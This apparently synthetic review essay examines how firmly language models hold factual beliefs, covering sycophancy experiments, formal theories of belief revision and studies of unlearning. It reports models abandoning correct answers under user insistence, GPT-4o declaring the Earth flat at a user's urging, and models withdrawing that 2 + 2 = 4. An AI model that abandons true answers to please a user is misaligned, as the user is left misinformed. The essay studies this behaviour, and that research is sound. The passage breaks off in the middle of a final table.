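# Whether language models hold some beliefs more firmly than others, and how this is measured

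## What it means for a language model to hold some beliefs more firmly than others

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns enough regularities from a very large body of writing to answer many factual questions correctly, but it gives up some correct answers more easily than others. Suppose a model answers two factual questions correctly, and does so again when the user rewords them. The user then objects to each answer and insists on a particular wrong one. The model repeats its answer to one question but adopts the user's answer to the other.

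Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested whether several models would keep their correct answers under pressure. One was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download. It answered 287 of 1,500 questions correctly in two different wordings. The researchers then pressed a wrong answer on it in up to four messages: a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. The model adopted the wrong answer on 159 questions and kept its original answer on the other 128. It had passed the same initial test on all 287, so that test could not be used to predict which answers would last. Some of the wrong answers may have been more tempting than others, or the wording of the objections may have suited some questions better. The model may instead have learned some of the facts more thoroughly, and only in that case would it make sense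 to say that it held them more firmly.

### How weights and prompt produce an answer

A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that did come next more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody enters facts directly, but the model learns to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because text usually continues that way. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without help from the prompt. The weights contain no separate entry for Paris whose firmness could be read off, because the same weights also help answer countless unrelated questions. Researchers therefore have to measure firmness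 indirectly.

Most publicly used models have also been finetuned, meaning trained further for a narrower purpose. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes one common form, in which people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the original model's weights to earn higher ones. Raters can reward truthfulness, but they also give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, according to earlier work reviewed in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). The same stage of training may therefore strengthen both true answers and the model's tendency to abandon them when a user disagrees.

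When someone uses a trained model, its weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. The prompt is all the text the model is given, including documents, the user's earlier messages and the model's own earlier replies. Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt, and the last layer's hidden states determine the probabilities of the next token. Each hidden state depends on both the weights and the preceding text, so the answer does too.

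Dutta and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, another small open model, which passed their two-wording test on 313 questions but abandoned its answer on 300 of them after an objection. When the researchers asked those 300 questions again in the same conversation, it answered 24 correctly. In a fresh conversation, with the same weights, it answered 267 correctly. The comparison is a little loose because the follow-up questions also differed in wording. A tighter test on 46 such cases kept the final question fixed. The model was right 16 times with the full exchange in the prompt, and 42 times when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement came before the final question. For most of these facts, the objection had changed the model's answer in that conversation without erasing its parametric knowledge.

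### A working sense of "belief"

Applied to a model, "belief" is a term of convenience. It means a claim that the model treats as true by some stated test of its outputs or internal states, and it implies nothing about consciousness. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, work with a functional test of this sort: does the model endorse the proposition, offer reasons for it and draw inferences from it? Hofweber and colleagues attach a number to belief. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probability of all the continuations that amount to assent, as(p), and of all those that amount to dissent, ds(p). The strength of belief is then

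cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.72 to assent, 0.08 to dissent and 0.20 to evasions, its strength of belief in p is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. Dividing by the sum of assent and dissent keeps evasions from being counted as doubt about p.

Hofweber and colleagues do not think that every model has beliefs in the strict sense. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of a model trained only to predict text is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. A state that encodes a popular error may improve them, because the text may contain that error. They think finetuning for truthfulness might make truth the standard for a model's internal states too. Researchers can measure whether a model's answer persists without settling whether it counts as a belief.

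A more troublesome doubt is that a model's outputs may express role-play or deference instead of belief. In one conversation that Sokol and colleagues report, a user asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to act on trust instead of its own judgment. The model declared the Earth flat and described horizons as boundaries and the sun as a lamp crossing the ceiling of a vast room. This could be a complete change of belief. It could equally be the model continuing a scene set by the user, in which case its beliefs may not have changed. Sokol and colleagues discouraged hypothetical acceptance in their prompts and did not count answers that the model marked as hypothetical, but they grant that unmarked pretence would look the same as a change of mind.

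A model's failure to challenge a false statement is poor evidence that it agrees with the statement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) records models that do not challenge a user's false statement in an ordinary request for information, although they can identify it as false when the user asks them to verify it.

Experiments can partly test whether a model is deferring to a user. Shapira and colleagues gave four commercial models of 2026, from OpenAI and Anthropic, multiple-choice questions together with a user's mistaken opinion. In one version, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader of factual correctness would see the answer. The mistaken opinion shifted the answers by about the same amount in both versions, which is evidence against the idea that the models were withholding a different answer that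 they would give to a more neutral audience. As Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show whether the models had reached a different verdict or were merely following the text in the prompt. Hofweber and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own measure, which captures only what they call revealed belief and would fail for a model that had learned to lie. Researchers can instead look for signs of truth and falsehood in a model's hidden states, though those signs need standards of their own.

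### Four properties that come apart

Several things can make a belief look firm. Belief probability is how strongly the model supports a claim taken alone, as in the ratio above. Stability is how far the belief persists when something else changes. Centrality is how many other beliefs would have to change if the model gave this one up. Truth can also make a belief look firm, but it is a relation between the claim and the world, not a feature of the model.

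A belief's probability should be distinguished from its stability, which is how hard the belief is to give up in the face of new evidence. Hofweber and colleagues conflate the two in passing when they write that a belief with a number closer to 1 is harder to give up. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it should not be true by definition, and *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case against it. A model with 30 billion parameters consistently and correctly answered "Marcelo Viana" when asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It switched when the prompt showed several simulated peers agreeing on another mathematician, Jacob Palis. On 995 questions that the same model had answered correctly in all of 30 attempts, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8% under similar interference.

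In this evidence, a perfect score can hide real differences in belief probability, because a model that gives the right answer 98 times in 100 will still produce thirty right answers in a row more than half the time. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured belief probability more finely in twelve open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They estimated it from hidden states with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label such as true or false. They then tested how well that probability predicted whether a belief would survive alongside other claims that the model accepted or left undecided. In the typical model, it accounted for less than half of the variation. Some of the rest is presumably noise, but belief probability and this kind of stability seem to be different properties. They give the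 example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, so only the claim about Oslo has a plausible rival.

Centrality, the extent to which a model's other beliefs depend on a given one, is a separate property. If the model replaced Viana with Palis, it would have to correct hardly anything else it states, however sure it had been of Viana. Sokol and colleagues put 2 + 2 = 4 at the other extreme, because all counting and measurement presupposes it. Two of the models they tested in October 2025, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 3.7, withdrew this claim after the researchers got them to make general concessions about knowledge and certainty, then applied those concessions to arithmetic, although one would expect such a central claim to be very stable. However, Sokol and colleagues chose the claim for its role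 in human thinking and did not establish that the models' other beliefs depend on it.

A false claim can also be central. For centuries, much of astronomy rested on the claim that the Earth stood still. Similarly, GPT-4o based a whole account of horizons, day and night on the false premise that the Earth is flat, though only within a conversation.

A false belief can also have a high belief probability and be very stable. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in its correct answers on the same set of questions. Delusions were common even in the larger open models. Qwen2.5 72B got about a quarter of the questions in one trivia collection wrong, and between 23% and 72% of these errors were delusions, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Models were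 less likely to abandon delusions than ordinary errors, both when prompted to reconsider and after finetuning that taught them to reject their wrong answers. As Dies and colleagues write, a judgment can be "highly stable without being reliable". High stability is therefore not always desirable, because a model should give up a false belief when someone corrects it.

### Stable against what?

Whether a language model's belief is stable depends on the perturbation, a change that researchers make deliberately to see which beliefs persist. A retraction is a true statement that the model counted as believing before the perturbation but not after it.

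Most experiments change the text the model reads by adding a user who disagrees, a misleading document or a panel of mistaken peers. How often a model gives way depends partly on the details of that text. One model's accuracy fell to 33.8% in the pilot study by Xu, Zhao and colleagues but stayed at 71% to 82% on similar questions in their main experiment, where the prompt contained only one interfering item. When Dutta and colleagues replaced their standard objection with twelve others that two people had written independently, the share of questions on which models gave way fell by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

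Other experiments change the model's weights. Finetuning can train a model towards a different answer, unlearning tries to remove a piece of knowledge, and the kind of knowledge editing relevant here alters selected weights so that the model states a different fact. Hofweber and colleagues point out that none of these methods resembles persuasion. The change comes from outside the model, which has no chance to weigh reasons for it. Starting a new conversation doesn't undo the change, whereas it undid most of the retractions in Llama 3.2 3B.

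Other experiments change the claims or labels that researchers use to read the model's hidden states, without changing its weights or arguing with it. Dies and colleagues, for instance, put another claim before a belief, in the form "Given x, P", and check whether the probe still finds enough support for P. Researchers can also change the labels used to train the probe, for example by counting a class of undecided statements as true, and see which of the model's apparent beliefs the probe then classifies differently. A retraction in such a test can occur without any change in what the model tells a user.

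Work on weights and hidden states requires access that companies rarely give to their commercial systems. Most of the evidence on firmness therefore comes from open models of up to about 72 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the newest and largest models. Researchers mostly study those through conversation, as in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues and by Sokol and colleagues.

### Three questions

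Whether models hold some beliefs more firmly than others involves several questions. One is whether their resistance to changing an answer varies between facts in a regular way. There are signs that it does. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models gave way to users' opinions at a rate of 0.13 on history and 0.15 on geography, compared with 0.24 on people and 0.25 on arts and entertainment. The pattern remained among questions of equal difficulty. The researchers suggest that models hold knowledge about particular people and works less firmly, an explanation that the figures are consistent with but don't establish.

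Another question is whether resistance depends on how well established a fact is. "Well established" can mean that the evidence for a claim is strong, or that the training text repeats the claim often and seldom contradicts it. Both are true of ordinary facts such as the location of Paris, so errors are more useful for telling the two apart. Xu, Yang and colleagues trained models on artificial data and found more delusions when false information made up a larger share of the data and when it was more consistent. This suggests that firmness comes from how often and how consistently the training text repeats a claim, rather than from whether the claim is true. It is also a reason to run experiments that control the training text.

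The order in which a model's beliefs rank by firmness may depend on how firmness is measured. To check this, researchers could rank a few hundred facts that a model answers correctly by how much argument it takes to change each answer, then by how much further training it takes, and then by how many rival claims each fact can coexist with. If the rankings largely agree, it is fair to speak of how firmly the model holds a fact. Otherwise, a claim about firmness means little unless it specifies the test.

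## Philosophical and formal accounts of firm belief

Philosophers and logicians have long asked why a person who meets contrary evidence gives up one belief and keeps another. Their answers differ, and each suggests a different experiment on a language model. But they wrote about people or ideal reasoners, and some of their assumptions may not hold for a model.

### Quine's web of belief

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that experience never tests a statement in isolation. If a thermometer in a pan of boiling water shows 90 °C, a cook may conclude that the thermometer is faulty, that she misread it, or that water boils at a lower temperature than she had thought. The reading conflicts with her beliefs as a whole, and logic doesn't determine which of them she should change. Quine concluded that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough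 of the others, and that no statement is safe from revision. As an example of such a revision, he mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, the logical law that either a statement or its negation is true.

Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street lies near the edge, because a visitor who found only wooden ones would drop that belief and perhaps a few related ones. Physics, mathematics and logic lie in the interior. The nearer a statement is to the edge, the more likely people are, in practice, to revise it rather than another. Quine attributes this to a natural tendency to disturb the whole system as little as possible.

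This explanation is close to the idea of centrality. With a model, separating the explanation from the behaviour is useful. A model might hold on to a claim because much else depends on it, or just because the training text repeats it often.

If a model's beliefs did form a web of this kind, contrary evidence should change its local claims before its general ones. When a prompt reports a copper wire that doesn't conduct electricity, the model should question the report, or whether the wire is copper, before it questions the theory of conduction. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, found mixed support for this prediction in models up to GPT-4. A mixed result might be expected, because no step in training checks whether a change to one claim fits the claims logically connected to it, but a model may still have learned the pattern from human writing, in which people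 mostly question particular observations before general theories.

### Wittgenstein's hinges

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described beliefs that are firm because inquiry presupposes them. In *On Certainty*, he contrasted doubting that Napoleon existed with doubting that the Earth existed 150 years ago. A historian could answer the first doubt with documents but not the second, because an old letter is evidence of the past only if the Earth existed when it was written. Wittgenstein compared the propositions that inquiry presupposes to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn.

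A hinge does not get its certainty from evidence, because any evidence for it would be no more certain than the hinge itself. People seldom learn their hinges explicitly. Wittgenstein says that he can discover his afterwards, like the axis around which a body rotates. Only the movement around it holds the axis in place. He also allows that hinges can shift over time, as a riverbed does.

How often a claim is stated in the training text may therefore be a poor guide to how firmly a language model holds it. Few authors write that the Earth existed a century ago, but almost all writing about history depends on it. If models acquire hinges, such claims should be hard to revise even though the training text rarely states them.

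The idea of hinges also casts doubt on direct questioning as a test. Sokol and colleagues persuaded two models to withdraw the claim that 2 + 2 = 4. If a model still added up prices correctly afterwards, it would still be relying on arithmetic as a hinge, and the withdrawal would seem to be only a concession in a philosophical debate. If its sums changed too, the hinge itself would have changed. A test of hinges should therefore examine how a model uses a claim in other tasks, as well as how it answers questions about the claim.

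### Entrenchment and the choice of what to give up

In the 1980s Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson turned the question of what to give up into a piece of logic. Their theory concerns an idealised believer, or agent, that has to stop believing some claim. If the agent believes A, B and "A and B" and must give up the last of these, it can't keep both of the others. Logic requires that at least one goes but leaves open which. Gärdenfors and Makinson settle the choice with an ordering that they call epistemic entrenchment. Writing A ≤ B for "B is at least as entrenched as A", they impose five postulates:

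1. Transitivity: if A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C.
2. Dominance: if A entails B, then A ≤ B. An agent that gives up B has to give up A too, so A cannot be the firmer of the two.
3. Conjunctiveness: either A ≤ (A and B) or B ≤ (A and B). Giving up a conjunction means giving up at least one of its parts.
4. Minimality: if the agent's beliefs are consistent, the claims it does not believe are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
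5. Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

These postulates require the agent to be able to rank any two claims by entrenchment, even unrelated ones. By conjunctiveness, at least one of the two claims, say A, is no more entrenched than "A and B". By dominance, "A and B" is no more entrenched than B. By transitivity, A is therefore no more entrenched than B. It also follows that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

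The ordering determines what the agent gives up. When the agent gives up a belief A that is not a logical truth, it keeps another belief B exactly when "A or B" is strictly more entrenched than A. The rule uses "A or B" because the theory lets an agent recover its old beliefs by adding A back, so after giving up A it still believes "if A, then B". If it also still believes "A or B", the two together entail B.

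Suppose an agent has to give up the belief that Oslo is the capital of Norway. Assuming that a capital lies in its own country, this belief entails that Oslo is in Norway, so "Oslo is the capital of Norway or Oslo is in Norway" is equivalent to "Oslo is in Norway". The agent keeps the belief that Oslo is in Norway only if it was more entrenched than the belief that Oslo is the capital. If the two were equally entrenched, the agent loses both.

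Lindström and Rabinowicz note that entrenchment and probability obey different axioms. For example, if ten independent beliefs each have a probability of 0.95, their conjunction has a probability of only about 0.60, but it is as entrenched as the weakest of the ten.

Entrenchment also differs somewhat from centrality. By dominance, a claim can't be more entrenched than anything it entails, so "all copper wires conduct" can't be more entrenched than "if this wire is copper, it conducts", although a law seems more central than any of its instances. Someone who finds that the wire doesn't conduct can still keep both claims by denying that it is copper, so the conflict with Quine is smaller than it appears. Klee, in *Problems with formal models of epistemic entrenchment as applied to scientific theories*, argues that three further postulates for entrenchment produce bizarre results in science,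 so it may be safer to start with plain facts than with scientific theories.

A language model with an entrenchment ordering should be consistent about which beliefs it gives up. Researchers could tell it that one of two claims is false, ask which, and repeat for many pairs. A model that gives up A rather than B, and B rather than C, should also give up A rather than C. Lindström and Rabinowicz derive entrenchment from similar choices, based on what the agent still believes when it has to deny "A and B". Their version lets some beliefs be incomparable, which seems more realistic for a model choosing between unrelated claims, such as a fact about Oslo and one about enzymes.

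### Ranks and resilience

An ordering doesn't show how much firmer one belief is than another. *Belief Revision* traces an alternative, which orders claims by their plausibility, to Wolfgang Spohn in 1987. His ranking theory expresses plausibility with numbers. The agent gives every possible state of the world a whole-number rank, with higher ranks for less plausible states and rank 0 for at least one state. The agent believes A if every state in which A is false ranks above 0, and the firmness of the belief is the lowest rank among those states.

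Suppose the agent believes A with firmness 3 and B with firmness 1. It then believes "A and B" with firmness 1, in agreement with Gärdenfors and Makinson. The numbers also measure how much contrary evidence each belief can take. Evidence of strength 2 against A leaves the agent believing A with firmness 1, while evidence of the same strength against B makes it believe that B is false. If a model worked like this, the strengths of independent objections would add up, and the order in which a user raised them would not matter.

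Brian Skyrms measures the resilience of a probability as 1 minus the largest change that a chosen set of evidence could produce in it. The result depends on which evidence the researcher includes in the set. Suppose someone knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about another. She gives each a probability of 0.5 of landing heads. After each coin lands heads ten times in a row, her probability for the fair coin is still 0.5. If she began by treating every possible bias of the unknown coin as equally likely, her probability for that coin is now 11/12, or about 0.92. Similarly, two answers from a model can have the same belief probability, but a document in the prompt can change one probability much more than the other.

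### Leitgeb's stability theory

On one simple account, an agent believes whatever it considers probable enough. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* points out two serious drawbacks of this account. An agent might believe A and believe B without believing "A and B", and its beliefs might contradict one another. A fair lottery with ten tickets and one winner shows both. With a belief threshold of 0.8, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, since the probability is 0.9. But it is also certain that one of the ten will win, so it doesn't believe that all ten will lose, and its beliefs can't all be true.

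Leitgeb (2014), in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, avoids this by requiring more than a high probability. He takes from David Hume the idea that belief is steadier than imagination and makes it exact with the help of Skyrms's resilience. Write Pr(X | Y) for the probability of X given Y. An agent believes X exactly when

Pr(X | Y) > r for every Y that has a probability above 0 and that the agent does not disbelieve.

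To disbelieve Y is to believe that Y is false. The threshold r is at least ½ and less than 1. In the lottery, the probability that ticket 1 will lose falls from 0.9 to 0.5 given that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win. The agent therefore suspends judgment about whether ticket 1 will lose, and does the same for every other ticket.

How strict the condition is depends on which claims Y ranges over. If the only tests were claims that the agent is certain of, the condition would be the same as the simple threshold. If every claim with a probability above 0 were a test, only certainties would count as beliefs. Leitgeb's condition lies between these extremes. He proves that under this condition, as long as the agent doesn't believe a contradiction, its beliefs are consistent and include all their logical consequences.

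Two beliefs, P and Q, and a third claim, x, illustrate the difference between probability and stability. The belief threshold is 0.8.

| | For P | For Q |
|---|---|---|
| Belief true, x true | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Belief true, x false | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Belief false, x true | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Belief false, x false | 0.08 | 0 |
| Probability of the belief | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of x | 0.22 | 0.22 |
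| Probability of the belief given x | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Taken alone, P and Q are equally probable. The probability that x is false is 0.78, which is below the threshold, so the agent doesn't disbelieve x, and x counts as a test. Given x, the probability of P is 0.20/0.22, or 0.91, which is still above the threshold, but the probability of Q drops to 0.12/0.22, or 0.55, which is well below it. If x and its negation are the only evidence in the set, P has a resilience of 0.99 and Q has a resilience of 0.65.

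P nevertheless fails Leitgeb's full test at this threshold. The agent doesn't disbelieve "x or not-P" either, because its negation, "P and not-x", has a probability of only 0.70. That leaves "x or not-P" with a probability of 0.30, and P is true in 0.20 of that. The probability of P given "x or not-P" is therefore 0.67, which is below the threshold. With a threshold of ½, both P and Q can pass, since their lowest conditional probabilities are 0.67 and 0.55.

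Leitgeb's full test includes every claim that the agent could build with "and", "or" and "not", but researchers who test a model use a list of ordinary statements, which is unlikely to include "x or not-P". Their tests are therefore more lenient than Leitgeb's, and their results depend on which statements are listed. The same is true of graded belief stability, the score from 0 to 1 that Dies and colleagues derive from his condition.

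The theory predicts that a language model's belief is fragile when the model has not ruled out other claims that count against it. Opposing claims that the model already rejects do not make the belief fragile. Researchers should therefore be able to use a model's other judgments to predict which of two equally probable beliefs it is more likely to abandon, before anyone argues with it.

Leitgeb explains rational belief as a stably high degree of belief. Staffel argues that it can't be, and the dispute remains open. Her objection is less of a problem for research on models, which can use stability to measure how firmly a model holds a belief without defining belief as stability.

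### Where a model may not fit

The formal theories assume that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* reports Isaac Levi's reply that the theory's set of beliefs contains what someone is committed to believing, which is more than she actually believes. This reading answers the objection about people but is hard to apply in experiments, because researchers observe what a model endorses, not what it is committed to. Under pressure, a model might withdraw "Oslo is in Norway" and still call Oslo the capital of Norway. That would violate dominance, and so would giving up a claim in one wording but not in a logically equivalent one. If such cases were common, the model would have no entrenchment ordering.

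Leitgeb's theory also requires coherent probabilities. In the example, the value of Q given x came from dividing one entry in the table by the sum of two. A model has no such table that anyone can inspect, so researchers have to measure its support for Q, for x and for "Q given x" separately, and these measurements may not be consistent with one another.

In the example, if a belief has a probability of 0.90, the cases in which it is false have a total probability of 0.10. These cases account for at most 0.10 of x's probability of 0.22, so the belief's probability given x must be at least 0.12/0.22, or about 0.55. Q is already at this limit. If a researcher measured 0.40 instead, no coherent set of probabilities could include 0.90 for Q, 0.22 for x and 0.40 for Q given x. The drop might still show how the model reacts to reading x, but it couldn't measure how strongly x counts against Q by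 the model's own probabilities.

Dies and colleagues ran a check of this kind, adapted to a logic in which a statement can be true, false or neither. For each pair of claims, they calculated how far they would have to adjust the measured probabilities to make them coherent. The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. This supports using Leitgeb's condition, at least in the open models they tested. Because the check takes two claims at a time, it does not show whether a model's probabilities are coherent across hundreds of claims.

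A further assumption is that there is one agent with one set of beliefs. With a language model, the agent could be the weights alone or the weights together with a particular conversation, and these may give up different beliefs first. When Dutta and colleagues started a new conversation with Llama 3.2 3B, it returned to most of the answers it had abandoned in the earlier one. Retraining a model and arguing with it may therefore produce different rankings of how firmly it holds its beliefs, without either ranking being wrong.

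These theories are still useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that such models describe how an ideally rational agent would manage its beliefs, so real believers will depart from them. The size of the departures is what matters for a language model. Leitgeb's condition is probably the most practical yardstick, because researchers can check whether the probabilities it needs are coherent.

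Another test, based on entrenchment, doesn't depend on probabilities. It checks whether a model's choices about which facts to give up follow a consistent order. Two hundred facts form about 1.3 million groups of three. If the model chose at random between any two facts, about a quarter of these groups would be circular, meaning that it would give up A before B, B before C, and C before A. A rate close to a quarter would mean that the model had no meaningful ordering, while a rate of one or two per cent would suggest an ordering with some noise.

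## Training experiments: whether facts seen more often are harder to remove

Researchers who control a language model's training text can study how it comes to hold some facts more firmly than others, which the theories of firm belief don't explain. They set how often each fact appears, try to remove the facts after training, and check which ones remain. The results mostly support the idea that facts seen more often are harder to remove. But a fact that appears often usually also appears in more wordings and alongside more other facts, and either could explain why it is harder to remove.

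### How repetition could build resistance

During training, gradient descent adjusts a model's weights more when the model gave the correct next token a low probability. Once the model predicts a fact well, each further exposure adds only a little support.

A toy model with a single number shows how this could make resistance a matter of degree. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Let a score z stand for the model's support for a fact, with a belief probability of

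p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The score starts at 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. Each exposure raises z by 0.1 × (1 − p), where 0.1 is the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of every step. If the steps are treated as continuous, the score after n exposures satisfies

z + e^z − 1 = 0.1n.

This gives a z of about 2.2 after 100 exposures and about 4.6 after 1,000. Training the model towards the opposite answer then lowers z by 0.1 × p per update, and it takes 10 × (z + 1 − e^(−z)) updates to bring z back to 0. That is about 31 updates after 100 exposures and 56 after 1,000, so ten times as many exposures take less than twice as many updates to undo. The opposing updates work quickly because the model gives the opposite answer a low probability, which makes each step large.

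The result depends heavily on how the fact is removed. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, runs training in reverse to make the correct answer less probable, rather than teaching another answer. In the toy model, each step lowers the score z by 0.1 × (1 − p), exactly what an exposure would have added at that point, so a fact seen ten times as often takes ten times as many steps to remove.

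| | After 100 exposures | After 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Score z | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Belief probability | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Updates towards the opposite answer needed to reach z = 0 | 31 | 56 |
| Gradient-ascent updates needed to reach z = 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

A test that only checked whether the model's preferred answer was correct would not distinguish the two facts.

Unlike this model, real models store facts in shared weights, so training on one fact can strengthen or damage another. They are also trained on the same fact in many contexts, and a model may complete one sentence about it correctly but fail on another.

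### Invented biographies

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested the effect of repetition in models they trained from scratch. They generated biographies of 10,000 invented people, covering each person's birth, education and employment, and 60,000 matching questions, such as which company a person had worked for. One group of about 1,670 people appeared in the training text ten times as often as another group of the same size. The four models had between 20 million and 210 million weights and followed the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers trained them on all the biographies but on the questions for only half of the people, excluding both groups. The models therefore learned how to answer such questions without being trained on the questions and answers later used in the test.

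The models learned the frequent group sooner, but by the end of training they scored about 80% on questions about either group. The researchers then tried to remove one attribute at a time, such as the employer, using only the questions. They compared gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training. Gradient ascent and SimNPO both make the correct answer less probable, but SimNPO changes the model less as the probability falls. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know". In all three methods, the training objective also rewarded the model for still answering questions about other people.

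Gradient ascent brought the smallest model's score on questions about employers well below 20% for both groups. Judged by these answers, the model had lost the frequent facts as thoroughly as the rare ones. But when the researchers gave it the beginning of a biography and let it fill in the employer, it kept about 20 percentage points more for the frequent group than the rare group. The results were similar for other attributes, for larger models and for SimNPO.

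Since all the people were invented, neither truth nor the strength of the evidence can explain the difference. A fact can become harder to remove just because the training text contains more passages about it. However, the ten passages about each person in the frequent group varied in wording, which the researchers drew from 50 templates per attribute, so this group had more variety as well as more repetition.

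Refusal training was an exception. After it, the models still completed at least 98% of the targeted biography details in both groups. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorised "I don't know", a reply that had never appeared in their training text. If so, this method changed how the models responded to questions but hardly tested how firmly they held the facts.

The experiment also suggests that facts are harder to remove from larger models. In larger models, gradient ascent suppressed answers to the targeted questions more effectively but left more of the biography knowledge in place. This comparison is less controlled than the one between groups, because the learning rate was 0.0002 for the two smaller models and 0.00008 for the two larger ones. The lower rate may have helped preserve the larger models' biography knowledge.

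### Facts from a real training corpus

Krishnan and colleagues then used OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers have published its training text. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that text, and used the counts to form a rare group and a frequent group.

| Type of fact | Median count in the rare group | Median count in the frequent group |
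|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Mixed questions from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |

The researchers unlearned one group of facts at a time while training the model to keep a group of intermediate frequency. For a similar loss of other abilities, the model lost the rare facts faster and more completely than the frequent ones. They tested the model with reworded questions, and also by showing it each question with its answer and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". In some runs the model stopped giving the frequent answers when asked, but still scored above 99% on the true-or-false test. The difference between rare and frequent facts was clearest for capitals and the mixed questions. For books, where the two groups were closest in frequency, it sometimes appeared on only one of the two tests.

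With OLMo-7B, refusal training was no longer an exception, at least for capitals and the mixed questions. That fits Krishnan and colleagues' explanation for the small models, because "I don't know" must have appeared many times in the ordinary text OLMo-7B was trained on.

The counts are only rough measures of exposure. *Othello* was in the rare group, with a count of 128, because the researchers searched for its full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*. Such errors probably make the effect look smaller than it is. A more serious problem is that frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways. China and Beijing occur together about 28 million times, compared with about 44,000 times for Aruba and Oranjestad, but Beijing also appears in more kinds of text, and a model learns far more facts that involve it. The biographies are better evidence that exposure itself makes facts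 harder to remove, and the OLMo-7B results show that the pattern also holds for real facts in a larger model.

A low score in either experiment does not prove that the fact has left the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which covers six unlearning methods and three models, reports that much of the supposedly removed knowledge came back when the researchers emphasised keywords in the prompt, without changing the weights. Unlearning experiments therefore measure how easily training can suppress a fact, which may differ from how easily it can erase one.

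### Pretrained and finetuned facts

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. A well-known fact usually appears far more often in pretraining than a new fact does in finetuning, so pretrained facts should be harder to remove. Many unlearning studies can't test this because, as *PULSE* (2025) points out, the standard benchmarks only test the unlearning of facts that the researchers have just added by finetuning.

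Studies that directly compare finetuned and pretrained knowledge mostly find that finetuned knowledge is easier to remove. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers tested five unlearning methods on Llama2-7B and judged its knowledge of invented people, learned in finetuning, to be more vulnerable than its knowledge of celebrities, learned in pretraining. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), Chew, Lu and colleagues used more closely matched material, comparing real faces with synthetic ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones in two models that take both images and text. With the same unlearning method and settings, performance on the finetuned items collapsed within one pass through the unlearning data, while performance on the pretrained items declined much more slowly.

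Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. A researcher can remove finetuned facts at no cost to the model's earlier knowledge by going back to the weights from before finetuning. No earlier version of that kind exists for pretrained facts. Under certain assumptions about how knowledge scores change with the weights, Chew and colleagues prove that removing these facts must damage other knowledge by at least

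μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K,

where γ is the required drop in the score for the target facts and μ, K and ε₀ are constants from the assumptions. The argument shows that a costless way to remove finetuned facts exists, but an unlearning method that starts from the finetuned weights need not find it. The measured collapse is more direct evidence.

However, the choice of method can reverse the comparison. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods alongside knowledge-editing methods that they had adapted to make a model refuse to answer. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer. A selective method should leave low scores on the facts targeted for removal and high scores on the rest.

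| Method, applied to Llama2-7B | Pretrained facts: targets / rest | Finetuned facts: targets / rest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.80 |
| AlphaEdit (knowledge editing) | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.25 |

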